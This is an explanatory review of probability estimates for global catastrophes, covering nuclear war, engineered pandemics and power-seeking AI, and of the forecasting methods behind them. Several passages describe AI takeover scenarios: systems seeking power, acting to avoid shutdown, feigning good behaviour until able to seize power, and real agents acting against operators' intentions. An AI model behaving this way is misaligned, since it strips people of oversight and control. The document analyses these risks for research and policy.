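Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled one route to war between the United States and Russia: one side wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches missiles in what it believes is retaliation. Their fault tree leaves out deliberate first strikes and launches that leaders did not order. It follows the stages of the US warning system:

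1. A satellite or radar detects a possible missile launch, and officers investigate. This happened between 43 and 255 times a year from 1977 to 1983.
2. If a second kind of sensor seems to confirm the launch, officers hold a threat assessment conference. They held two a year in three of those seven years and none in the other four.
3. If the evidence still looks convincing, the president joins a missile attack conference and decides whether to launch. The researchers knew of no such conference in the United States. Russia reached the equivalent stage once, in 1995, after Norway launched a scientific rocket.

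In calm periods, a false alarm leads to war only if it is confirmed, raised to the third stage and followed by a decision to launch. In a crisis, officers already half expect an attack, so an alarm from a single sensor can be enough if they can't explain it in time. Leaders might have up to half an hour to decide about a missile from the other side's territory, but almost no time if it seems to come from a submarine near the coast.

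Some of these inputs come from data and others are closer to guesses. The researchers took one crisis every 50 years as the most likely rate, which counts only the Cuban missile crisis, and three every 50 years as the upper limit. No leader has launched on a false alarm, so they first treated every probability of a launch from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, then updated on the record. If an event has not happened in *n* opportunities, this method gives it an average chance of 1/(*n* + 2) at the next one. Applied to the 1995 incident alone, it gives a one in three chance of a launch. That figure reflects the starting assumption far more than any knowledge of how leaders behave.

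They then ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input from its range.

| Assumption | Median annual chance | Mean annual chance | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would believe one only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

Crises account for about half of the mean risk in the first row, although these inputs put the two countries in crisis only about 0.16% of the time. At the model's rate of about 0.027 crises a year, a 1% annual risk from crises implies that each crisis has roughly a 40% chance of ending in war. Because the published results are rounded, that chance could be anywhere from about 20% to 55%. Anyone who finds it too high has reason to doubt the headline figure as well.

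Barrett and colleagues found that the result depends most on how long leaders have to decide, how many confirmed alarms occur, whether an apparent attack comes from land or sea, and how willing leaders are to launch. The chance of nuclear terrorism is also very uncertain, but it barely affects the result because ordinary false alarms are much more common.

The historical record is a weak check on the estimate. The researchers assumed that the warning systems had worked in much the same way for 37 years. Going that long without a war rules out only annual probabilities above about 8% (at 95% confidence). If the true annual probability were 2%, there would still be a 47% chance of seeing no war in that time. The alarm counts were also three decades old, because the US military had stopped publishing them in the mid-1980s, and the model assumes that Russian systems behave like American ones.

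The model is more useful for comparing policies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If each took its forces off alert half the time, and the other couldn't tell when, the risk would fall to about 0.5%. An error in the assumed number of crises would change all these figures together, so the policies would still rank in much the same order.

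### Using near misses

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett later extended the approach to 14 routes to war and compiled 60 historical incidents in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (2018). They declined to calculate a probability because that would require judging how close each incident came to war, and historians disagree. For example, by one account, a Soviet submarine commander ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis and another officer refused to allow the launch, but by another, the submarine was never close to firing.

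A rough calculation shows how much depends on this judgement. The 60 incidents cover about 73 years. If each had an independent 1% chance of becoming a nuclear war, the average risk was about 0.8% a year, and if each had a 0.1% chance, it was about 0.08% a year. The record is consistent with either chance per incident. An average of 5% per incident is hard to believe, because there would then have been less than a 5% chance of getting through all 60 without a war.

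### A chain of premises for AI catastrophe

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The underlying idea is that power helps achieve almost any goal, so capable systems have reason to gain it. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column shows what the overall probability would be if that row's premise were certain and the others kept their values.

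| Premise | Probability | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands how to gain power and outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 6.4% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 12.8% |
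| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, for example over $1 trillion | 65% | 7.9% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith reported as about 5%. Raising any one of them by a tenth raises the result by a tenth, so the lowest probabilities could increase it most because they have the most room to rise. The two lowest, at 40% each, are for the premises that safe systems are much harder to build and that people could not contain the failures. If both premises were certain, the total would be 32%.

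In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to several premises can produce a revision of that size. Raising the probability of each of the first five by 15%, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes 75%, is enough to double the total. Few people could say confidently whether they would give such a premise 40% or 46%. Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable and says readers should hold them "very lightly".

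The structure does let people locate their disagreements. Someone who doubts that capable systems tend to seek power can assign lower probabilities to the third and fourth premises, while someone who expects governments to react strongly to early failures can assign a lower one to the fifth. Carlsmith (2023) reports superforecasters' reviews of the individual premises in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

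### Extinction risk from engineered pandemics

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used a shorter chain of estimates. They started with an earlier risk assessment, which put the annual chance that a US laboratory accident with a modified pathogen would start a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. This gives a 0.016% to 0.8% annual chance of a pandemic. They also assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to an existential catastrophe, which gives an annual existential risk of between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million.

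The result depends most on the last assumption, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie call "somewhat arbitrary" and meant to be very conservative. Replacing it with one in 100 would make the result 100 times as high, a bigger change than the 50-fold range from all the earlier inputs.

They also extrapolated from past attacks. If the number of deaths follows a power law, the share of attacks that kill more than *N* people is roughly *N* to the power −0.5, so about 14 in a million would kill more than 5 billion. If there is one attack a year, and such a disaster has a one in ten chance of causing extinction, the annual risk of extinction is 1.4 in a million. But only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents they cite killed anyone, and it killed five people. An estimate for 5 billion deaths extrapolates far beyond that record, and changing the exponent from −0.5 to −0.6 would divide the estimate by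 about nine.

Specialists have given much higher estimates. At a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, or about 0.02% a year, which is 160 to 14,000 times the estimates above. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that their models leave out the main source of future risk, the possibility that advanced weapons will become much easier to make. Their estimates might therefore be far too low, but the survey is weak evidence too, because it was informal and its participants had no training in estimating probabilities.

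### Where multiplication goes wrong

A chain of probabilities gives the right answer only if each later figure takes full account of the earlier steps. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three safeguards fail, and each fails half the time. Multiplying 50% three times gives 12.5%. But suppose all three depend on how hard the AI systems are to control. If control is hard, each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. When the two cases are equally likely, the chance that all three fail is:

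0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

To get this result from a chain of probabilities, the analyst must assign 50% to the first failure, 82% to the second and 89% to the third, because each failure is evidence that control is hard. Carlsmith warns that people may struggle to imagine this updating properly. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* adds that people hesitate to give very high probabilities, which lowers the product.

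The review also objects that the premises encourage readers to ask whether a particular system would take power, when safety requires that no developer anywhere deploys one that does. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying such a system, the chance that at least one would do so is 64%. An analyst could instead start from survival, list five things that must go right and give each an 80% chance, which would put the chance of survival at only 33%. People who hesitate to give high probabilities will tend to underestimate whichever outcome they break into steps. Carlsmith tried to guard against this with an appendix that uses fewer premises and states them in both positive and negative forms. If the two versions give different answers, some of the inputs must be wrong.

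A chain of premises can also leave out other routes to the same disaster. Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that do not fit his premises, though he called the adjustment unprincipled. In the online discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one critic objected that this still left Carlsmith more than 90% sure of avoiding such a disaster, which the critic thought far too confident. Carlsmith answered that people who refuse to split a claim may overlook how many separate things must be true for it to hold. An analyst can limit both errors by also estimating the overall risk directly and explaining any large difference between the two estimates.

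The fault tree also treats some events as independent when they may be linked. It assumes, for instance, that terrorists would not time a nuclear attack to coincide with a crisis between the United States and Russia. If they did, the risk from terrorism would be higher than the model's estimate.

Multiplication can also make an estimate look more uncertain than it is. Beard and colleagues point out that multiplying all the low ends of the inputs, and then all the high ends, gives too wide a range, because several extremes rarely coincide. For example, if three independent log-normal inputs each have a tenfold 90% range, multiplying the ends gives a thousandfold range, whereas the true 90% range of the product is only about 54-fold. Simulations such as the one for nuclear war avoid this mistake, but they can't account for errors in the structure of the tree.

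### The dispute over methods

Beard and colleagues rated each method on the quality of its results and on how easily a small research group could use it.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Usefulness | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Medium | Low |
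| Well-adapted scientific models | High | High | High | Very low |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | Low | High |
| Simple surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |

They place the Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculations in the first row. Their complaint is that researchers keep quoting weak estimates when better ones exist.

Seth Baum, a co-author of the nuclear models, replied in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He argued that, according to the ratings, the methods with the best results are also the hardest to use. He also argued that analysts cannot separate the probability of a catastrophe from its severity. Beard and colleagues had set the threshold at the collapse of civilization, but most of the estimates they reviewed give the chance of an event, such as a nuclear war, not the chance that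 it would cause a collapse. Baum's own fault tree has the same limit, since its median of 0.9% a year is the chance of an inadvertent war. If one such war in ten led to collapse (an invented figure), the median risk of collapse would be 0.09% a year.

Third, Baum argued that analysts do not always need to quantify a risk. If a measure reduces a risk and has no drawbacks, it is worth taking however large the risk is, and officials often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure.

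Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted the trade-off between rigour and ease of use but argued that the field was doing so badly that it could easily improve both. According to their original paper, for example, a few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, and writing down the assumptions behind a guess takes almost no effort. Baum is right about the limits of the best methods, but those limits are no reason to skip these easy improvements. His point about severity matters more for rankings, because a list that mixes the chance of an event with the chance of a collapse can put risks in the wrong order.

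### RAND's case against comparing probabilities

The three models do not give a clear ranking, even when their estimates are converted to annual chances, because they count different outcomes. The median for inadvertent nuclear war is 0.9%, which includes any launch on a false alarm. Carlsmith's original 5% comes to about 0.1%, and the engineered-pathogen chain gives at most 0.00008%, but both count only existential catastrophes. The pathogen figure also rests on a deliberately low guess.

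In a 2024 report for RAND, a US policy institute, Willis and colleagues assessed the six hazards that Congress had named. They reported likelihoods where they could find them but did not use them to compare or rank the hazards. Published estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80%.

The researchers gave two reasons for not comparing the risks mainly by probability. First, the evidence is too sparse. AI is new, supereruptions are rare, and scientists poorly understand how extreme climate change would unfold. Surveys of experts would probably not help with very new or poorly understood risks, so the researchers would have little confidence in a probability from any source. Second, the risks come from such different processes that comparing them this way "would submerge more information than it would reveal". An orbit obeys known physics, for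 example, while the risk of nuclear war changes with the decisions of a few leaders.

Instead, they asked the same questions about every hazard: how it would cause harm, what the consequences would be, what people could do about it and how good the evidence is. They considered damage to ecosystems, society and human capabilities as well as deaths. Describing a hazard this way can show where to intervene even if nobody can estimate the chance of each step towards harm. An earlier RAND paper had similarly used simple fault trees to lay out three pathways to inadvertent nuclear conflict.

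They then plotted 13 example scenarios by how widely the harm would spread and how good the evidence is. The plot separates natural pandemics from deliberate ones, and AI that worsens existing dangers from AI that pursues its own goals. It is meant to guide action, since governments can make detailed plans for well-understood risks but need research and adaptable plans for the others. The positions are judgements, and the plot cannot show which of two global, poorly understood risks deserves more money.

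Willis and colleagues still concluded that overall risk had been rising in recent years and would probably keep rising over the next decade. They cited the pace of technological change, weak global governance, failures of human development and interactions between hazards as reasons. They expected the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay level or fall and the other four risks to increase, though they had little confidence about how much AI risk was changing.

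Analysts need less information to judge whether total risk has risen or fallen than to rank the individual risks. If four of six risks rise, the total can fall only if the other two fall by more, and the risk from large asteroids is already so small that eliminating it would hardly change the total. But this reasoning still depends on some rough probabilities, and it does not show whether the total rose by 1% or doubled.

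Many decisions depend on the size of the risk. Baum and colleagues give the example of keeping nuclear missiles ready to launch, which may deter an attack but also makes a mistaken launch more likely. If high alert cut the annual chance of a deliberate attack from 0.3% to 0.1% and raised the chance of a mistaken launch from 0.1% to 0.2%, the total would fall from 0.4% to 0.3%. If it instead raised the chance of a mistaken launch to 0.5%, the total would rise to 0.6%. Describing both pathways without estimating their probabilities therefore can't show which policy is safer. Baum and Barrett make the same argument about budgets, which require comparing how much each measure reduces the total risk for its cost. Officials who fund one programme over another are implicitly acting on a probability, even if they refuse to state one.

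RAND's objections apply more strongly to a single ranking of risks than to the use of ranges to test particular decisions. The submarine proposal, for example, greatly reduces the modelled risk whether or not leaders would believe a false alarm in calm times, so officials could support it without settling that question. They would still have to consider its drawbacks, such as the chance that one side would exploit the other's trust to prepare a surprise attack.

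Analysts can also use numbers to show how little they know more clearly than a single probability does. A 50% probability could come from strong evidence on both sides or from no evidence at all. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) urges policymakers to use tools besides probability when they assess AI. Beard and colleagues describe one such approach, in which the analyst states separately how far the evidence supports each outcome. For example, an analyst might judge that evidence of humans adapting well gives 30% support to their surviving the next thousand years and 10% to their dying out, and leave the other 60% unassigned.

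### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In a 2025 review, ÓhÉigeartaigh includes novel bioweapons among the hazards for which scholars often have little data and must rely on judgement. He adds that interactions between risks make estimates even harder. The crucial estimate for engineered pathogens, the chance that a pandemic would end civilization, is therefore still a guess.

More new evidence has emerged about AI. In May 2026, Lohn wrote that there was little empirical evidence on catastrophic AI risk. The AI-agent incidents that the UK's AI minister later described to parliament happened that summer. These incidents are precursors, much like the false alarms in the nuclear model. They support Carlsmith's first premise, that people can build systems capable of planning, and they show that systems can act against their operators' intentions. They did not come close to causing the enormous damage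 that his fourth premise requires.

The incidents could also lower the estimate for the fifth premise, because the minister judged that existing precautions would almost certainly have prevented them. Carlsmith thought visible failures might lead developers and governments to tighten their controls, as nuclear accidents did, but he warned that this could fail if capabilities grew too fast or if systems behaved well until they had a real chance of taking power. To turn the incidents into a rate, analysts would need to know how many comparable runs passed without trouble and how close each failure came to serious harm.

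## Asking experts and forecasters for probabilities

Carlsmith's chain of premises and the estimates for engineered pathogens relied on the judgement of one or two authors. Researchers can instead collect probabilities from many people under fixed rules, which is called expert elicitation. An early attempt was the informal survey at the 2008 Oxford conference. The median participant gave a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would kill a billion people by 2100 and the same chance that it would cause extinction, according to a summary of later forecasts by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. Taken literally, these answers imply that any AI disaster big enough to kill a billion people would kill everyone. Participants may have believed that, or they may have given the same round number twice. Researchers can't tell which if they ask only once and don't collect reasons.

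### How a good elicitation works

Organizers start with a question that an outsider could later settle. If the question is "Will AI cause a catastrophe?", two people can agree about what happened and still disagree about the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks whether over a tenth of the world's population will die within five years. The answer depends mainly on the number of deaths, though someone must still judge whether AI caused them.

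The format of the answer can also affect estimates. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about extinction, the median estimate was 5% when people answered in percentages and about one in 15 million when they answered in odds. The two versions of the question also gave different example probabilities for comparison, so the switch to odds may not explain the whole drop. In the online discussion of the Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one of its employees guessed that experts and experienced forecasters would be less easily swayed. That is plausible but needs testing, because even a hundredth of the effect would change an estimate several thousandfold.

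The choice of panel can bias a survey's results, because people who worry about a danger are more likely to study it and to agree to take a survey about it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this selection bias among the weaknesses of expert surveys, along with framing effects and anchoring, which is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Organizers can reduce selection bias by including people from several fields and forecasters with no stake in the subject.

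Participants should first answer alone. If a respected colleague has already said 10%, others may move towards that figure, and the organizers won't learn what each person thought independently. OTexts' *The Delphi method* describes a process in which a facilitator collects first answers and the reasons for them, sends the panel a summary, and asks everyone to revise their answers. The facilitator can repeat this until the answers settle, and then combines them. Keeping answers anonymous makes it easier to disagree with senior people. But agreement at the end is weak evidence of accuracy, because people also converge when they defer to the majority or get tired of arguing.

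Rewards for accuracy give participants a reason to report what they really believe. A common rule, the Brier score, penalizes forecasters by the square of the gap between their probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If someone believes the chance is *p* but reports *r*, the expected penalty is:

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

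Only the last term depends on the reported probability, and it is smallest when *r* = *p*. Someone who believes the probability is 5% and reports 5% expects a penalty of 0.0475, while exaggerating to 20% raises the expected penalty to 0.07.

For rare catastrophes, this incentive almost disappears. Someone who believes 0.1% and reports 0.01% understates the risk tenfold, but the expected extra penalty is less than one in a million. A logarithmic rule works better because its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so anyone who says zero faces an unlimited penalty if the event occurs. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, also recommend giving forecasters practice with probabilities below 1%.

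### Rewarding forecasts about 2100 today

Neither rule can reward a forecast about 2100 until 2100. Karger and colleagues propose a method called reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's estimates:

1. The organizers assign forecasters with good records to separate teams at random.
2. Each team predicts the other team's median answer to a long-range question.
3. The organizers compare the prediction with the actual median, which they can do within days.

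If the other team's median forecast for an engineered pandemic by 2100 is 3%, a prediction of 4% earns more than a prediction of 20%, because its squared error is 0.0001 rather than 0.0289.

The method relies on an argument from game theory. If forecasters expect the other team to study the evidence carefully, they can best predict its answer by doing the same. When everyone does this, each forecaster's best strategy is to look for the true answer. But people would score just as well if they all agreed in advance to answer 1% to every question, so Karger and colleagues want rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical.

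Reciprocal scoring also gives people little reason to use unusual knowledge in their forecasts. A biologist who knows of an overlooked danger might put the risk at 10% but expect everyone else to say 3%, and would then score best by predicting 3%. Organizers can ask for both numbers, but the reward still depends on the 3%. Karger and colleagues suggest checking the method on questions that resolve soon, where they say reciprocal and ordinary scores are highly correlated. Nobody can yet check whether the correlation holds for forecasts about 2100.

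### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute applied these ideas in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have a proven record on short-term questions. Hadshar reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but also says that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the first figure can't be right. The experts were 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks, 9 in climate, and 15 who studied long-run risks in general.

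The tournament had 59 questions and four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later in teams that mixed the two. In the last stage, they could read another team's arguments and revise their forecasts again. The organizers used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030 and gave prizes for explanations that helped other people forecast well.

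Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The next table shows median forecasts by hazard.

| Hazard | Who answered | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
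|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 3% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.074% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | – | – | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | – | – | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | Superforecasters | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
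| Any cause | Superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% | 1% |

The superforecasters' ranking depends on the threshold. They considered nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast for each risk suggests that they expected about 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, but only about 2% of nuclear ones. Many doubted that extinction by AI was practical, arguing that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would gain little from tracking them down. Those who gave higher figures replied that a system might act first to avoid being shut down, and that a single success would be enough.

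The superforecasters' median estimates for separate hazards also add up to less than their median estimates of total risk. For catastrophe, the sum is about 8.0%, not far below the 9.05% they gave for any cause. For extinction, it is 0.47%, less than half of the 1% total. Some of the gap may come from dangers missing from the list, but medians need not add up even when the list is complete. If three people each gave 1% to a different hazard and zero to the other two, the median for every hazard would be zero, although each person's total would be 1%.

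The pathogen figures deserve less weight than the rest because the Institute asked about engineered pathogens only in a single survey after the tournament. Its funders worried that discussing them could spread dangerous information. Superforecasters considered extinction from nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction from an engineered pathogen. Ord ranked the two the other way, putting existential risk over a century at 3.3% from engineered pathogens and 0.1% from nuclear war, a 33-fold difference. His definition of existential risk includes outcomes short of extinction, but that alone hardly explains the reversal.

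In the same follow-up survey, participants estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 if artificial general intelligence, described as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, arrived by 2070. Under that condition, the median rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among AI experts. If only such AI could cause extinction, the superforecasters' answers imply at most about a 23% chance that it arrives by 2070 (0.225 ÷ 1), although medians give only a rough guide. Much of their low estimate may therefore have reflected doubt that AI would advance quickly, rather than confidence that advanced AI would be safe.

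The tournament stopped taking forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later found that participants, especially superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress. Its forecasts are now more useful as a record of what informed people believed in 2022 than as current estimates.

### Why debate changed few minds

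*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters discussed the questions for four months with money at stake, but neither group materially changed the other's views. This was partly because of the format. Participants had to spread their attention over many questions and communicated through written comments, often with people they knew only by username. The two groups began working together only after months of effort, when many participants had lost energy. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

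The groups differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that gives existential risk high priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background material on AI extinction listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, which could have anchored participants who had no firm view. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and biological risks, so a general sense of how dangerous the world is may explain some of the disagreement about AI.

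The participants most worried about AI and those least worried agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-run indicators, even though their largest disagreement was about extinction by 2100. If both groups expect the same events by 2030, those events won't show which group is right about 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a smaller follow-up with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. These estimates show how far apart informed people can be on the same question, but not the typical spread of opinion, because the organizers chose participants who disagreed.

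In the main tournament, people who were better at predicting others' estimates tended to give lower estimates of risk. The five AI experts in the top fifth on this measure gave a median 3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% among all AI experts. Superforecasters scored higher than experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' estimates. Both groups predicted experts' estimates about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so their scores may partly reflect familiarity with each other.

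Participants did not allocate money by probability alone. When asked to assign a hypothetical extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share of each. But when superforecasters divided $50 billion in an imagined world with no existing spending on catastrophic risks, their final answers gave the most to nuclear weapons. Hadshar suggests that they considered AI underfunded at the time, which would explain both results.

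### LEAP's forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress

The Institute's LEAP project surveys the same people repeatedly, so researchers can separate changes of opinion from changes in who answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. The researchers chose people policymakers would be likely to consult, so catastrophe specialists dominate the panel less than they did the 2022 group. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and explained their answers in writing. LEAP also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

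The ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It used the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, but its forecasts were conditional on the pace of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe.

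| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarizes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the difference by 2030 is more than twelvefold.

The estimates for the three horizons also show how experts expect the annual risk to change over time. In the rapid scenario, if no catastrophe happens before 2031, the chance of one between 2031 and 2050 is 1 − 0.95/0.99, or 4.0%. That is about 0.2% a year, much the same as before 2031. After 2050, the implied rate falls to about 0.1% a year. In the slow scenario, the rate is highest between 2031 and 2050, at about 0.05% a year. These rates are approximate because the median expert for one horizon may not be the median expert for another.

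In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for governments and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

An earlier LEAP survey asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. The Institute first reported the average answers, 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, as the chances that experts gave those scenarios. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the answers are not the scenario probabilities an analyst would need to calculate an overall risk. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would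 answer 20% for rapid while giving it no chance. *Introducing LEAP* shows the Institute's corrected wording.

If an analyst used the shares as probabilities anyway, moderate progress would have the remaining 49% chance. If the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 under moderate progress lies between the 2% for slow progress and the 10% for rapid progress, the overall risk would be between 3.8% and 7.8%. That range is wide, and it depends on a misreading of the answers. The answers also date from 2025 and may no longer reflect how fast experts expect AI to advance.

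### The Delphi study of 24 AI risks

The headline result of *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT Delphi study, is that 18 of 24 AI risks have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and surveyed them in September, October and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The 24 risks ranged from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons and AI systems that pursue unintended goals.

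Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Substantial" included up to 99 casualties, "severe" up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" more than a million. Each level also had equivalents for other kinds of harm, such as financial loss and damage to rights or democracy. Spreading the points let experts express uncertainty that they couldn't show with a single rating.

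They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Between rounds, the researchers showed the experts how others had answered and why. The forms already contained each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

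| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

The intervals show the uncertainty in the panel's average, not the spread of individual opinions. They overlap so much that the order of these four risks is unreliable. With mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%. The researchers described the mitigations only briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

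The 18 figures do not give a combined probability, because the risks are probably correlated and the categories overlap. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, the result could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. But if all the risks led to the same few disasters, that chance could be as low as the highest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability and warn against inferring that it is high.

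The panel may also have been more worried than AI experts in general. The researchers invited 826 people through channels they could track, and 163 (20%) of them completed the survey. Others nominated themselves through a public form. Letting people rate only risks in their own specialities makes the ratings better informed, but it may also select those most concerned about each risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and note that their experts had no established record as forecasters.

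### Why the figures do not belong in one ranking

The headline figures for AI are 21.5% from the Delphi study, 10% from LEAP and 2.13% from the 2022 superforecasters, but they are not directly comparable because they are answers to different questions.

| Study | What counts | Period | Assumption | Who answered | Figure for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | A billion deaths | To 2100 | None | Conference participants | 5% |
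| Tournament, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dead within five years | To 2100 | None | AI experts; superforecasters | 12%; 2.13% |
| LEAP, 2026 | Same | To 2100 | Slow; rapid AI progress | Experts from several fields | 2%; 10% |
| Delphi study, 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | Five years | No new safeguards; pragmatic mitigations | Specialists in AI risk | 21.5%; 12% for dangerous capabilities |

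The difference in time horizon is the easiest to remove, because LEAP's forecasts for 2030 cover almost the same period as the Delphi study and an analyst can use them instead of the figures for 2100. Doing so widens the gap. LEAP's median for 2030 is 0.08% or 1%, depending on the pace of progress, while the Delphi panel's figure for dangerous capabilities alone is 21.5%.

The difference in thresholds probably explains most of that gap. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, over 800 times the Delphi study's million deaths. An event also meets the Delphi threshold if it does $100 billion in damage. That is an even lower bar, because it equates each death with a $100,000 loss, which few people would consider as bad as a death. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot tests because some AI risks already cause more damage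 than that each year.

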